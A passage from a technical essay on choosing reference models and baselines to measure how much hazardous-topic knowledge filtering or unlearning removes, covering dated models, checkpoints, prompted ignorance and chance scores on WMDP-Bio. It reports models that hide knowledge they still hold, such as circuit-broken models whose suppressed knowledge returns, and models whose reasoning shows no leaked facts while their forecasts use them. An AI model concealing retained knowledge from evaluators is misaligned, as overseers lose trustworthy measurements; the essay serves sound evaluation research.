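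Calculating a removal share requires an actual reference value, and a series of model sizes is much better for estimating it than a single model. Researchers can train filtered and unfiltered pairs with the tested model's recipe and the same filter, fit the slowdown against compute, extend the line to the tested model's compute, and convert the result back into a loss. This takes fairly little compute. In a compute-optimal series like Rathi and Radford's, the five smaller models together use about 42 percent as much compute as the largest, and the whole series, filtered and unfiltered, would use about 5 percent as much as one Deep Ignorance run.

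The small models need careful tuning, because a badly tuned filtered model has a high loss and looks more ignorant than it is. Lourie and colleagues fitted power laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the loss at 268 million, about eight times the largest size fitted. They couldn't fit a reliable law with 16 or fewer training configurations per size, and the law was accurate only with 256. Independent fits to the same sizes diverged beyond 268 million. If a series ending at 1.8 billion parameters could also be extrapolated eightfold, it would support an estimate up to about 14 billion. That is probably optimistic, since the slowdown is calculated from two fitted lines and errors in either affect it.

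The series should also vary the number of training tokens per parameter, which *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) identifies as critical for extrapolating scaling laws reliably. The Deep Ignorance models were trained on about 80 tokens per parameter, so a series trained only at 20 might not reliably predict their behavior.

Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, recommend checking a fit against sizes left out of it and against repeated runs with different random seeds. They also show that uncertainty about the slope matters more the further the line extends. Suppose the beekeeping series puts the exponent of the slowdown between 0.2 and 0.4, with a best estimate of 0.3, and treat the slowdown of 10 at 10²⁰ operations as exact:

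| Compute of the tested model | Unfiltered loss | Slowdown | Reference loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.00 | 16 to 25 | 2.64 to 2.77 |
| 10²³ | 1.26 | 40 to 160 | 1.83 to 2.10 |

At 10²¹ operations, a tested model whose loss rose to 2.64 would have a removal share between 84 and 100 percent. At 10²³, a model whose loss rose to 1.83 could have a share from 68 to 100 percent. Even these ranges assume the line stays straight, and a threshold like the one Gu and colleagues found could put the true value outside them.

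## Models and checkpoints from before the topic appeared

For some topics, nobody needs to build a filter. A language model whose training text ends in 2018 learned nothing about COVID-19, because nobody had written about it yet. If such a model already exists, a researcher can download a reference instead of training one. It helps to keep three things apart here:

- A *dated model* has trained only on text from before a fixed date, its knowledge cutoff.
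- An *earlier checkpoint* is one of the tested model's own, saved before training reached the topic.
- *Instructed ignorance* means giving a present-day model a prompt to answer as if it were still 2018.

A model instructed to answer as if it didn't know the topic still has knowledge of it in its weights, so it is an example of suppression and can't be a reference model. Researchers have used such models as stand-ins for ignorance anyway, because they take almost no effort to set up.

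None of the three helps much with beekeeping. Plenty of beekeeping manuals were published in the nineteenth century, so even a model with a 1913 cutoff has probably learned terms such as "propolis". A reference chosen by its cutoff date needs a topic that began at a known time, such as a virus, a law or a company.

### How developers build dated models

Developers of a yearly series of models can train each one from scratch or continue from the previous year's model. In *Time Machine GPT*, Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) trained twelve models from scratch, with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. Each model in the series, called TiMaGPT, has 117 million parameters and was trained on 2.5 billion tokens, 60 percent from news and 40 percent from Wikipedia. The researchers reconstructed Wikipedia's pages as of 31 December of each year, and drew the news from a five-year window that favoured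 recent articles. The amount and mix of text are the same every year, so the models should differ only in what people had written by each cutoff and in random variation between training runs.

ChronoGPT follows the other design. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a first model on 21 billion tokens, about three passes through a collection of pre-2000 text. They then trained the model further on each later year's text in turn, producing 26 checkpoints from 1999 to 2024. (The first version of ChronoGPT had 124 million parameters, and later versions have about 1.55 billion.) Two adjacent checkpoints share almost all their training, so chance accounts for less of the difference between them, but the later one has always had more training. Starting with the 2013 data, the team also added text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.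 Loss on general text fell sharply at that point, so a comparison across that year combines the effects of new facts and better data.

Other developers have built the Ranke-4B family, which iamwil's *History-LLMs Project* describes as 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. The developers train them from scratch on 80 billion tokens, using the architecture of Qwen3, a modern open model family.

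*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. The researchers trained it on about 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 onwards, going through the corpus about 2.6 times. Nearly 98 percent of the corpus comes from scanned books in Harvard's library. They also built a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because a modern one has a vocabulary drawn from modern text. The example conversations used to turn a model into a chatbot usually come from living people or modern models, so the researchers instead took the answers from pre-1913 documents, allowing only words from the source passage and a short list of function words such as "the".

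### Testing the cutoff

Researchers usually test for leaks by asking a dated model about events before and after its cutoff. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) made chat versions of ChronoGPT, listed three US presidents in order and had each version name the next one. The models were right in 67 of 83 cases within their knowledge window and in none of the 73 cases after it. On six major events, such as the Brexit referendum, they scored 76 out of 80 before the cutoff and 0 out of 76 after it. These results are reassuring for famous facts, but a dozen of those can't reveal a leak about anything more obscure.

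Luo and colleagues built a much larger test from 2,344 events in Wikipedia's timelines, covering 1700 to 2025. They first measured how surprising each event was to a model by prompting it with a short description and the year, then computing the loss on those words alone. They reported the loss in bits per byte (the loss in nats divided by ln 2 and by the length of the text in bytes) to allow models with different tokenizers to be compared.

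TypewriterLM's loss averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. Over a description of 100 characters, that difference adds up to about 26 nats. The losses of other historical models also began to rise around their own cutoffs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, the loss stayed roughly flat across the centuries, so recent events aren't simply harder to predict. (On the 38 events after its own cutoff in 2023, Llama's loss was higher too.)

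A rise like this is good evidence that most of the later text is missing, but it doesn't rule out leaks. The average loss over hundreds of events can rise even if the model has learned a few of them. The loss may also rise because a sentence contains the word "television", whether or not the model knows about the event.

Luo and colleagues also asked each model whether it knew about an event and, if so, what it was and when it happened. They dropped events whose description gave away the year, then kept the 1,744 that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a modern model, could answer questions about. Gemini also graded the answers by two criteria. The strict one required the right year and some correct detail that wasn't in the question, and the relaxed one required only the detail.

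The table includes two smaller historical models, TimeCapsuleLLM and GPT-1900, and a larger one, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained Talkie on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931.

| Model and cutoff | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
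| TimeCapsuleLLM, 1875 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-1900, chat version, 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM, base model, 1913 | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, chat version, 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Talkie, base model, 1930 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Talkie, chat version, 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

TimeCapsuleLLM shows the least knowledge of events after its cutoff, but this isn't evidence that its corpus excluded them. The model gave no fully correct answers about the period it trained on, so it would have scored zero on later events even if its corpus had been full of them. Luo and colleagues also argue that recall of events after the cutoff can measure leakage only in a model that recalls events from before it.

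TypewriterLM is a milder case. Its chat version missed 94 percent of the events from before its cutoff, although the books it was trained on must have covered many of them. Dividing its recall of later events by its recall of earlier ones partly corrects for this. Under the strict criterion, the model recalled 1 of 1,168 later events and about 36 of 576 earlier ones, a ratio of about 1.4 percent. The relaxed criterion gives about 3 percent. The ratio is a better guide than the raw recall of 0.1 percent for later events, but it is still crude, because the strict figure rests on a single answer and a leaked event may appear in far fewer documents than an event from before the cutoff.

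Talkie's strict recall of earlier events rose from 2.9 to 34.5 percent with chat training, which mostly teaches a model to answer questions. Most of that knowledge was presumably already in the base model. A base model can therefore look ignorant of things it has stored, and a researcher who compares a chatbot with a dated base model may require the chatbot to look more ignorant than it should.

### Documents with the wrong date

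Luo and colleagues traced some of their leaks to likely sources. TypewriterLM could date the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918, probably from a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*. An earlier version could describe the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the House of Representatives. Library catalogues may date a long-running series by its first year, in these cases 1882 and 1789, so later volumes could pass the filter.

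Levine and colleagues mention modern introductions and footnotes in old works as another source of leaks. They filtered Talkie's corpus with a classifier for anachronisms, but the model can still give some correct details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, checked a corpus of Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and found 13 scans from collections of modern editions still in copyright. None of them could be identified from their catalogue dates. Dates inside the text are also unreliable, since a loan from 1908 may run until 1968 and scanning software can misread 1289 as 1989. Kocur estimates that, even after filtering, 0.04 to 0.38 percent of the corpus is later text from a library of transcribed literature, partly because the library classified translations by the age of the original. That is roughly 3 to 26 million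 of the corpus's 6.7 billion tokens, an amount comparable to the missed Spanish stories in the experiment by Shilov and colleagues.

DGoettlich, a developer of Ranke-4B, described a stricter rule for dates in an online exchange with vintermann (2025). The team drops a document if the date is uncertain in its source, and uses the latest date if several are possible. This loses some good text, but for a reference model that is usually better than keeping text that may be too recent.

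Web pages have a similar problem, because their owners update them without changing the publication date (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*). TiMaGPT avoids this by using Wikipedia's revision history, in which each revision has its own date.

### Stated cutoffs

Most models aren't dated models, so a researcher who wants to use one as a reference has only the developer's stated cutoff. Developers publish the cutoff to tell users when answers may be outdated. It may apply only to pretraining, with newer data used in later training stages.

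Paleka and colleagues give an example from GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Biden met Xi in 2023, it reported no knowledge of a meeting. When the system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it answered correctly with 15 November. This doesn't prove that the model had learned of the meeting, because newspapers had discussed a November visit in October and it may have guessed the day. Still, the example shows that a model's denial is poor evidence of ignorance. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the release date, which is a firm upper limit if the weights don't change afterwards and the system prompt adds nothing new.

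A model's stated training cutoff can also be later than the period its training data actually covers. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched the pretraining text of OLMo-2, an open model, for distinctive phrases from the statements and minutes of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. They found 68 percent of the documents released up to 2021 and none of those from 2023. The latest document they found was from 2 November 2022, about a year before the model's stated cutoff. OLMo-2 may still have learned about 2023 from other sources, but a researcher should check that the original model knew a topic from that year before concluding that filtered continuation removed it.

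### What else differs in an older model

Even a perfectly dated model differs from the tested model in more than the topic, including in how much data it trained on. He and colleagues note that Qwen-1.5-1.8B, a modern model close in size to their ChronoGPT, trained on 2.2 trillion tokens, about 31 times as many. Old text is also of lower quality. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on conventional scans of old text learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same text. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent.

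Some of what looks like ignorance in a historical model is unfamiliarity with modern wording. Luo and colleagues tested several models on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday common sense in which the model picks the most likely ending to a short description. They first removed questions that needed modern knowledge, which changed most scores very little. They then rewrote the remaining questions in the language of around 1800, so that someone baking cookies might instead bake biscuits at the hearth. The score of TypewriterLM, a historical model, rose from 36 to 40 percent, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66 to 54 percent.

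To separate these effects, Levine and colleagues trained a modern twin of Talkie with the same architecture and amount of compute, but on recent web text. The twin did better on standard tests, and removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Because Talkie still did worse on the remaining questions, a low score on a modern topic can't be attributed entirely to ignorance of that topic when such a model is used as a reference.

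### Adjacent years

Two models from the same yearly series, with cutoffs a year or two apart, have nearly the same style and ability. TiMaGPT's developers tried to confirm this with benchmarks, and the average score stayed between 48.4 and 49.0 for all twelve models. These similar averages are weaker evidence of equal ability than they seem, because some of the tests were too hard for every model. On HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the models scored about the same as random guessing. On a third test all twelve had exactly the same score, which may mean that they always gave the same kind of answer.

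COVID-19, which emerged in December 2019, shows how to choose the year of a reference model. In a test by He and colleagues, the ChronoGPT chat models completed a sentence about the global economy in 2020. The 2019 model began its answer with "H1N", the 2020 model with "Spanish flu", and the 2021 model with "coronav", the start of the right word. The 2020 model is a bad reference even though it fails the question, because the pandemic had been in the news for most of a year by December 2020 and the model had almost certainly trained on text about it.

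Suppose we take the 2021 model, train it further on text that doesn't mention the pandemic, and measure its loss on the correct answers to two sets of questions. The losses below are invented:

| Model | Pandemic questions (nats) | Questions on older facts (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 6.7 | 2.4 |
| 2018 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| 2019 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| 2020 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 2021 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 2021 after filtered continuation | 3.5 | 2.0 |

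The loss on pandemic questions rose by 3.0 nats. With the 2020 model as the reference, the distance to ignorance is 2.8 nats, so the removal share is 107 percent and the topic seems to be gone. With the 2019 model, the distance is 6.0 nats and the share is 50 percent.

The 2019 model has had two years' less training than the tested one, and the earlier rows allow a correction for this. Before the pandemic, the loss on these questions fell by 0.1 nats a year because the models were improving. If this had continued, a 2021 model that had never encountered the pandemic would have a loss of 6.3 nats, and the removal share would be 52 percent. The correction is small because the models are so similar. Filtered continuation left the loss on older facts unchanged (last column), so general damage doesn't explain the rise in loss on pandemic questions.

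A still better reference would come from training the 2019 checkpoint further on text from 2020 and 2021, with text about the pandemic removed. This would take little compute, because ChronoGPT used only about 2.6 billion new tokens per year on average. Filtering would be difficult, because a large share of what people wrote in those years mentions the pandemic. A model can also learn a lot about coronaviruses from text on the 2003 SARS outbreak, so the test questions should cover details that were new in 2020.

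Drinkall and colleagues trained the 2022 TiMaGPT model further on 1 billion tokens from the datasets of earlier years. This was a filtered continuation in which the missing topic was everything that had happened since. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on the names of 310 national leaders who took office between 2013 and 2020. The further training moved the 2022 model only part of the way towards the dated models. Its perplexity on leaders' names was still too low when the added data came from well before they took office, and the same was true of the words "coronavirus" and "COVID-19" when the data came from before the pandemic.

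The further training was 40 percent as long as the original run, which is far more than most developers could afford. This extra training may have made the model slightly better at predicting any text, which could explain part of the remaining gap on names. It can hardly explain the gap on "COVID-19", a term that didn't exist before 2020. Without the dated models, the rise in perplexity might have looked like successful removal. The experiment didn't include a relearning test, so it is unknown how much of the rise was only suppression.

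### When guessing beats chance

Dated models can also show how a model scores when it cannot know the answer, which doesn't always match the score from random guessing. Arunkumar and colleagues asked models whether US economic growth was above 2 percent in a given quarter between 2000 and 2024. They measured AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen quarter with strong growth than to one with weak growth. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

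A ChronoGPT model with a 2011 cutoff scored 0.64 overall and about 0.6 on the quarters after its cutoff. It could do this without having seen the outcomes in training because strong and weak quarters cluster in time, so a general tendency to associate some dates with growth can match the outcomes by coincidence. Seven modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. Compared with chance, even the weakest of them appears to have memorized something, but it scored only 0.02 higher than the 2011 model. In a similar test on whether the Federal Reserve had raised or cut interest rates on a given date, models that couldn't have seen the answer in training reached 0.79, and Arunkumar and colleagues drew no conclusions from that test.

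They also compared how well individual dated checkpoints did on quarters before and after their cutoffs. If the models remembered outcomes, they should have done better on the earlier quarters. The differences ranged from −0.19 to +0.12, and all the confidence intervals included zero. With 100 yes-or-no questions and models this small, the comparison was too weak to show whether the models remembered outcomes. A test of removal based on adjacent yearly models would need many more questions, preferably about specific facts and scored by loss.

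### Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint

An earlier checkpoint of the tested model is an attractive reference because it has the same architecture, tokenizer and data sources. But developers normally shuffle pretraining data, so text on every topic appears from the start of training.

If a fraction *p* of the documents covers a topic, the probability that none of the first *n* documents covers it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*pn*). Suppose one document in 10,000 is about beekeeping. After 50,000 documents, the chance that the model hasn't encountered the topic is below 1 percent. The pretraining corpus that O'Brien and colleagues used has about 410 million documents, so this point comes about 0.01 percent of the way through, when a model can barely form a sentence. A checkpoint saved 1 percent of the way through would already have trained on about 400 beekeeping documents.

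Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint works if the topic entered training late. This happens with models like ChronoGPT, which train on text in date order, and with topics that appear only in a later stage such as annealing. If developers publish the data for each stage, evaluators can search the earlier stages for the topic. They need to do this because a specialised dataset added at the end may overlap with web pages from the beginning.

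Rolling back to a checkpoint from before the topic appeared also discards everything else the model learned after that point, and experiments with injected facts have measured the resulting damage. The checkpoint will usually be less capable than the tested model, which tends to make real removal look incomplete. Repeating the rest of the training without the topic, as Nadkarni and colleagues did for altered documents, produces something close to a matched reference but requires more compute.

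*Revisiting the Past* (2025) presents a way to use an old checkpoint while keeping the later training. The method, Model State Arithmetic, uses the checkpoint to compute a "forget vector" θ_f, which represents the influence of the unwanted data on the weights. It then subtracts a multiple of this vector from the finished model's weights θ_D:

θ_unlearn = θ_D − αθ_f

An optional term, +βθ_r, helps preserve what the model learned from the data that should stay. This method takes less compute than repeating the full training run, but the weights θ_D come from training on the topic, so the resulting model isn't a reference model and needs to be compared with one, like any other attempt at removal.

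### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Researchers who test how well models forecast events face a similar problem when they use questions whose answers are already known, because a recent model may have learned those answers in training. Some therefore tell the model to use only what was known before a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works, using nine models and about 470 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

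About 200 of the questions were settled before all of the models' cutoffs, and about 275 after all of them. The researchers scored each forecast by its Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. Without any instruction, the models did much better on the earlier questions, because they had learned many of the outcomes. The researchers then told them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, when none of the questions had been settled. If this had made the models ignorant of the outcomes, they would have done equally badly on both sets.

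The instruction closed 48 percent of the original gap in Brier scores, leaving 52 percent. The remaining gap was 0.086 for models with special training in step-by-step reasoning and 0.064 for the others, which implies an original gap of roughly 0.14. The instruction closed 91 percent of the gap for business questions but only 33 percent for politics, perhaps because elections and wars get much more coverage.

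Li and colleagues have good evidence that the later questions were not simply harder. Human forecasters on Metaculus scored almost the same on the earlier questions (0.232) as on the later ones (0.243). Li and colleagues also looked at questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. On these, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions whose answers neither could have learned.

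Reading the models' reasoning doesn't reliably reveal the problem. When the reasoning models wrote out their steps, almost 99 percent of their answers mentioned nothing after the stated date, yet their gap was 0.097. Sometimes the leak was obvious, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100 percent that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited the ratifications by Turkey and Hungary.

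*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) helps explain why instructions fail. It tested three models on questions whose right answer depended on the supposed date. The models gave the older answer in about 82.5 percent of cases when the question asked directly for a fact that had changed, such as who was president. They did so in only 19.2 percent of cases when the question didn't ask about the later event but the event affected the answer. For example, a model told that it is 2018 and asked when the Tokyo Olympics will take place should say 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 hasn't happened yet.

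Two reasoning models did better on these indirect questions, scoring about 50 and 70 percent. But Li and colleagues found larger gaps in reasoning models than in other models. Better reasoning may therefore help a model work out what it should say in 2018, but not stop its later knowledge from influencing a forecast.

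## Chance performance on multiple-choice and completion tests

The easiest reference to obtain is the chance score, which can be calculated without running a model. On a test with four options per question, random guessing is right 25 percent of the time on average, so researchers often treat this as the score of a model with no knowledge of the topic. Always answering "A" gives the same score if each letter is correct equally often. The standard error of a random guesser's score on *n* questions is √(0.25 × 0.75 / *n*). For the 1,273 questions of WMDP-Bio, this is 1.2 percentage points, so a random guesser would usually score between 22.6 and 27.4 percent.

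*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives 25 percent as the chance level on WMDP-Bio and treats lower accuracy as more successful forgetting. *EvoMU* (2026) and *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) report one minus accuracy, so higher is better. Random guessing would score 0.75 on that scale. The strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* is close to ignorant of the topic but would score only 0.60, because it answers about 40 percent of the questions correctly.

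### Guessing from the options

Suppose the question about the sticky resin in the hive has four options: honey, nectar, wax and propolis. A model that has never seen a text on beekeeping may still know that honey and nectar are sugary liquids, which leaves two options and a 50 percent chance of guessing correctly. A model that can rule out one wrong option in every question and guesses among the rest scores 33 percent on average without knowing any of the answers.

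Some cues to the right answer have nothing to do with the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP-Bio. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest answer was correct in 42 percent of the questions. Options such as "All of the above" were also usually correct. Gemma 2B, a small chat model, tended to choose them regardless of the other options, and picked "All of the above" even when the researchers moved it to the top of the list.

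One way to measure all these cues together is to hide the question and show a model only the options. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tried this with four language models on three popular tests. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the letter that was most often correct, and larger models tended to do better than smaller ones. The researchers checked whether the models had memorised the tests and found no strong evidence that they had. They recommend reporting the options-only score as a stronger baseline.

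On WMDP-Bio, O'Brien and colleagues ran the same check with three open models. Without the questions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7 percent, Llama 4 Scout 51.4 percent and OLMo 2 32B 50.1 percent. Llama 3.3's stated cutoff is December 2023 and the test came out in March 2024, so memorised test questions are unlikely to explain that model's score.

These three models know a lot of biology and can apply it to the options, so we can't conclude that an ignorant model should score 50 to 55 percent. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) examined the written reasoning of models that had seen only the options of school science questions. The models used shallow cues, but they also recalled facts about the options, discarded false ones and tried to work out the missing question. When they tried to reconstruct the question, they got its meaning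 right 83 percent of the time if their answer was correct and 9 percent of the time if it was wrong.

A model that never learned the topic would be worse than a well-informed one at inferring answers from the options alone. The well-informed model's options-only score is therefore too high a reference, and a model whose knowledge was only suppressed could easily pass as ignorant. Chance is too low, because using it means assuming that an ignorant model gets nothing from the options. The right value is probably somewhere in between, and finding it requires testing a model that is actually ignorant.

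### Scores of the filtered and unfiltered models

O'Brien and colleagues identified 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question. If the three had been guessing independently, they would have had only about 20 such questions in common. The researchers called these the shortcut questions and the other 868 the robust ones. They then tested their unfiltered model and the two models they had trained on text without the topic:

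| Questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| 405 shortcut questions | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| 868 robust questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| 1,076 completion questions | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

The strong-filter model scores 15 points above chance on the full test, so anyone who expected an ignorant model to score 25 percent would conclude that the filter had failed.

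The shortcut questions still measure some knowledge of the topic. If choosing the longest answer were the only way to do well on them, the filtered models should score about as well as the unfiltered one. But the strong-filter model is 24 points behind the unfiltered one on the shortcut questions and only 8.5 points behind on the robust ones. Knowledge of the topic evidently helps a model exploit the options, or perhaps these questions are just easier for a model that knows the subject. Dropping them therefore loses some information about what a model knows, along with the cues.

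The robust questions still contain cues, because O'Brien and colleagues dropped a question only if all three models got it right from the options alone. Subtracting the 405 shortcut questions from each model's options-only total gives scores on the remaining 868 of about 34 percent for Llama 3.3, 29 percent for Llama 4 Scout and 27 percent for OLMo 2. A filtered model that scores 34 or 35 percent when shown the question therefore demonstrates little knowledge of the topic, though the filter may have let some through.

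The extra multiple-choice training described earlier raised the scores of the unfiltered and weak-filter models by about 2 points each. After this training, the weak-filter model scored 35.8 percent on the robust questions, nearly 11 points above chance. A tested model that gets more of this training than its reference could gain a couple of points that look like retained knowledge.

Differences of a percentage point or less mean very little here. The paper reports the strong-filter model's score on the robust questions as 34.7 percent in one place and 35.4 percent in another, a difference of about six questions.

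### Taking the options away

A completion test removes most of these cues. The evaluator gives the model the question alone and calculates the log-probability of each answer as a continuation. Longer answers have lower total probabilities because they contain more tokens, so the evaluator divides each log-probability by the answer's length, which *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) measures in characters. The answer with the highest result counts as the model's choice. Random scores would still give 25 percent accuracy, since there are four candidates.

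Some questions make no sense in completion form, such as those that ask which of the following is the most serious. O'Brien and colleagues used o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to find 197 of these and removed them, which left 1,076. On this set the strong-filter model scored 24.4 percent and the weak-filter model 26.8 percent. The standard error for random guessing is about 1.3 points, so both scores are within the range expected from guessing. On this test, chance is a good description of how an ignorant model behaves.

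Completion tests, however, produce a smaller range of scores. Even the unfiltered model reached only 36.3 percent, 11 points above chance. Completion tests are harder because a model may recognise an answer among alternatives that it would never have produced by itself. A model that scores near chance on a completion test, including a filtered model, could therefore still have partial knowledge.

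Still, multiple-choice tests seem to measure a good deal besides recall. Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, outscored the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model on the full multiple-choice test (61.0 against 52.8 percent), but the two scored about the same on the completion test (36.2 and 36.3 percent). O'Brien and colleagues also tried to extract knowledge from the filtered models by adding an optimised disturbance to their internal activations, which they tuned on 32 separate questions until the model answered those correctly. The disturbance was surprisingly effective on the robust multiple-choice questions but not on the completion test. The researchers suspect that it taught the models a general skill at multiple-choice tests, since it is unlikely to have taught them virology.

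### Calculating the removal share

To write the removal share as a formula, let *s*₀ be the score before the intervention, *s*₁ the score after it and *s*_ref the score of the reference:

removal share = (*s*₀ − *s*₁) / (*s*₀ − *s*_ref)

The formula works with loss too, because both differences are then negative and the signs cancel.

Suppose a researcher puts the unfiltered model through some intervention, and it then scores 28 percent. What this means depends on the test and on the reference:

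| Test | Before | After | Reference | Removal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust questions | 43.2% | 28% | Chance, 25% | 84% |
| Robust questions | 43.2% | 28% | Strong-filter model, 34.7% | 179% |
| Completion questions | 36.3% | 28% | Chance, 25% | 73% |
| Completion questions | 36.3% | 28% | Strong-filter model, 24.4% | 70% |

The choice of reference hardly matters on the completion test, but it changes how to interpret the results on the robust questions. Compared with chance, the intervention appears to have removed most of the knowledge and left a little. But the resulting score is far below that of the filtered model, which shows what ignorance alone would produce, so the intervention must have done something besides remove knowledge.

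A chance baseline also underrates interventions that work. If an intervention removed the topic perfectly and left the model with the strong-filter model's score of 34.7 percent, its removal share against chance would be just 47 percent. The researcher might then tune the method to reach 25 percent, but it could gain the other 53 percent only by making the model worse at using the options, through suppression or damage.

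Small ranges also make the removal share unstable. With the filtered model as the reference, a one-point difference in score changes the share by 12 percentage points on the robust questions and by 8 on the completion test. Each score has a standard error of more than a point, so shares of 70 and 80 percent are practically indistinguishable.

### Scores below the reference

A model that is ignorant of a topic still favours long answers, rules out implausible ones and applies what it knows about neighbouring subjects. A model that scores well below this baseline has either lost these abilities too or has a mechanism that keeps it from giving the right answer.

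In the scores EleutherAI published with the Deep Ignorance models, the strong-filter model gets 35.4 percent on the robust questions. The unfiltered model gets 29.5 percent after circuit breaking, which scrambles its activations when the topic comes up. A version also trained to resist disturbances designed to bring the knowledge out gets 27.4 percent, which is a removal share of 205 percent.

On the completion test, this last model scores 24.4 percent, the same as the strong-filter model, for a removal share of 100 percent. Its average on four general benchmarks is 56.4 percent, against 56.1 percent for the unfiltered model. These results alone would suggest that the topic had been cleanly removed. But O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, with or without the additional training, quickly stopped working when they trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The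 filtered models' scores didn't rise under the same training. The knowledge was still in the circuit-broken models' weights, and of the two tests, only the multiple-choice one had shown a sign of this, a score that was too low.

Circuit breaking lowered the strong-filter model's score on the robust questions from 35.4 to 25.0 percent, although the model had little knowledge of the topic to suppress. Its completion score barely changed (24.4 to 26.1 percent). So most of those 10 points probably came from cues and general biology that the model could no longer use after circuit breaking. Some of the drop may reflect general damage to the model, since its general average also fell by 3 points. With the additional training, however, the filtered model still dropped to 27.8 percent on the robust questions, and its general average didn't fall.

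A score clearly below 25 percent usually means that something in the network still distinguishes the right answer from the others, because a model has to avoid the right answer systematically to do worse than guessing. The exception is a model that has stopped giving valid answers, for instance because it refuses or produces gibberish. Evaluators can check for this by counting invalid answers separately.

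### A 33 percent reduction relative to chance

Normalising by chance is also common in research on filtering itself. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe an experiment at the AI company Anthropic. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on ordinary data and the other on data from which they had removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both models in a pair trained on the same number of examples. On multiple-choice questions from WMDP, accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. Chen and colleagues report this as a 33 percent reduction relative to the random baseline:

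(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

This has the form of a removal share with chance as the reference, so it assumes that all 8.7 points above chance come from knowledge that a perfect filter would have removed. If cues in the options are worth 4 points to a model that knows nothing about the topic, such a model would score 29 percent, and the reduction is 2.9 out of 4.7 points, or 62 percent. If the cues are worth 5.8 points, the filtered model is already fully ignorant. We can't distinguish these cases from the two scores alone. Even if we accept 25 percent as the reference, the uncertainty in the scores means the removal share could be anywhere from about 27 to 40 percent.

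The same calculation gives odd results for the Deep Ignorance models. The strong-filter model's accuracy above chance is 46 percent lower than the unfiltered model's on the full test and 105 percent lower on the completion test. The models are the same in both cases, and only how much the cues help has changed.

The choice of baseline matters little for Chen and colleagues' main purpose, which was to choose between filters and thresholds. They calculated every percentage from the same unfiltered score and the same 25 percent baseline, so a different baseline would have changed the percentages but not the ranking. The choice matters more if someone takes "33 percent" to mean that a third of the knowledge was removed, or wants to use the filtered model as a reference for ignorance. The model is a poor reference if it still has two thirds of the knowledge, but it may be quite a good one if most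 of the remaining 5.8 points come from cues. A completion test on the same two models would help to decide which is the case.

### When chance is a fair reference

Chance is the right reference if a model can't infer the answer without knowing the fact. Whether it can depends on both the facts tested and the answer options.

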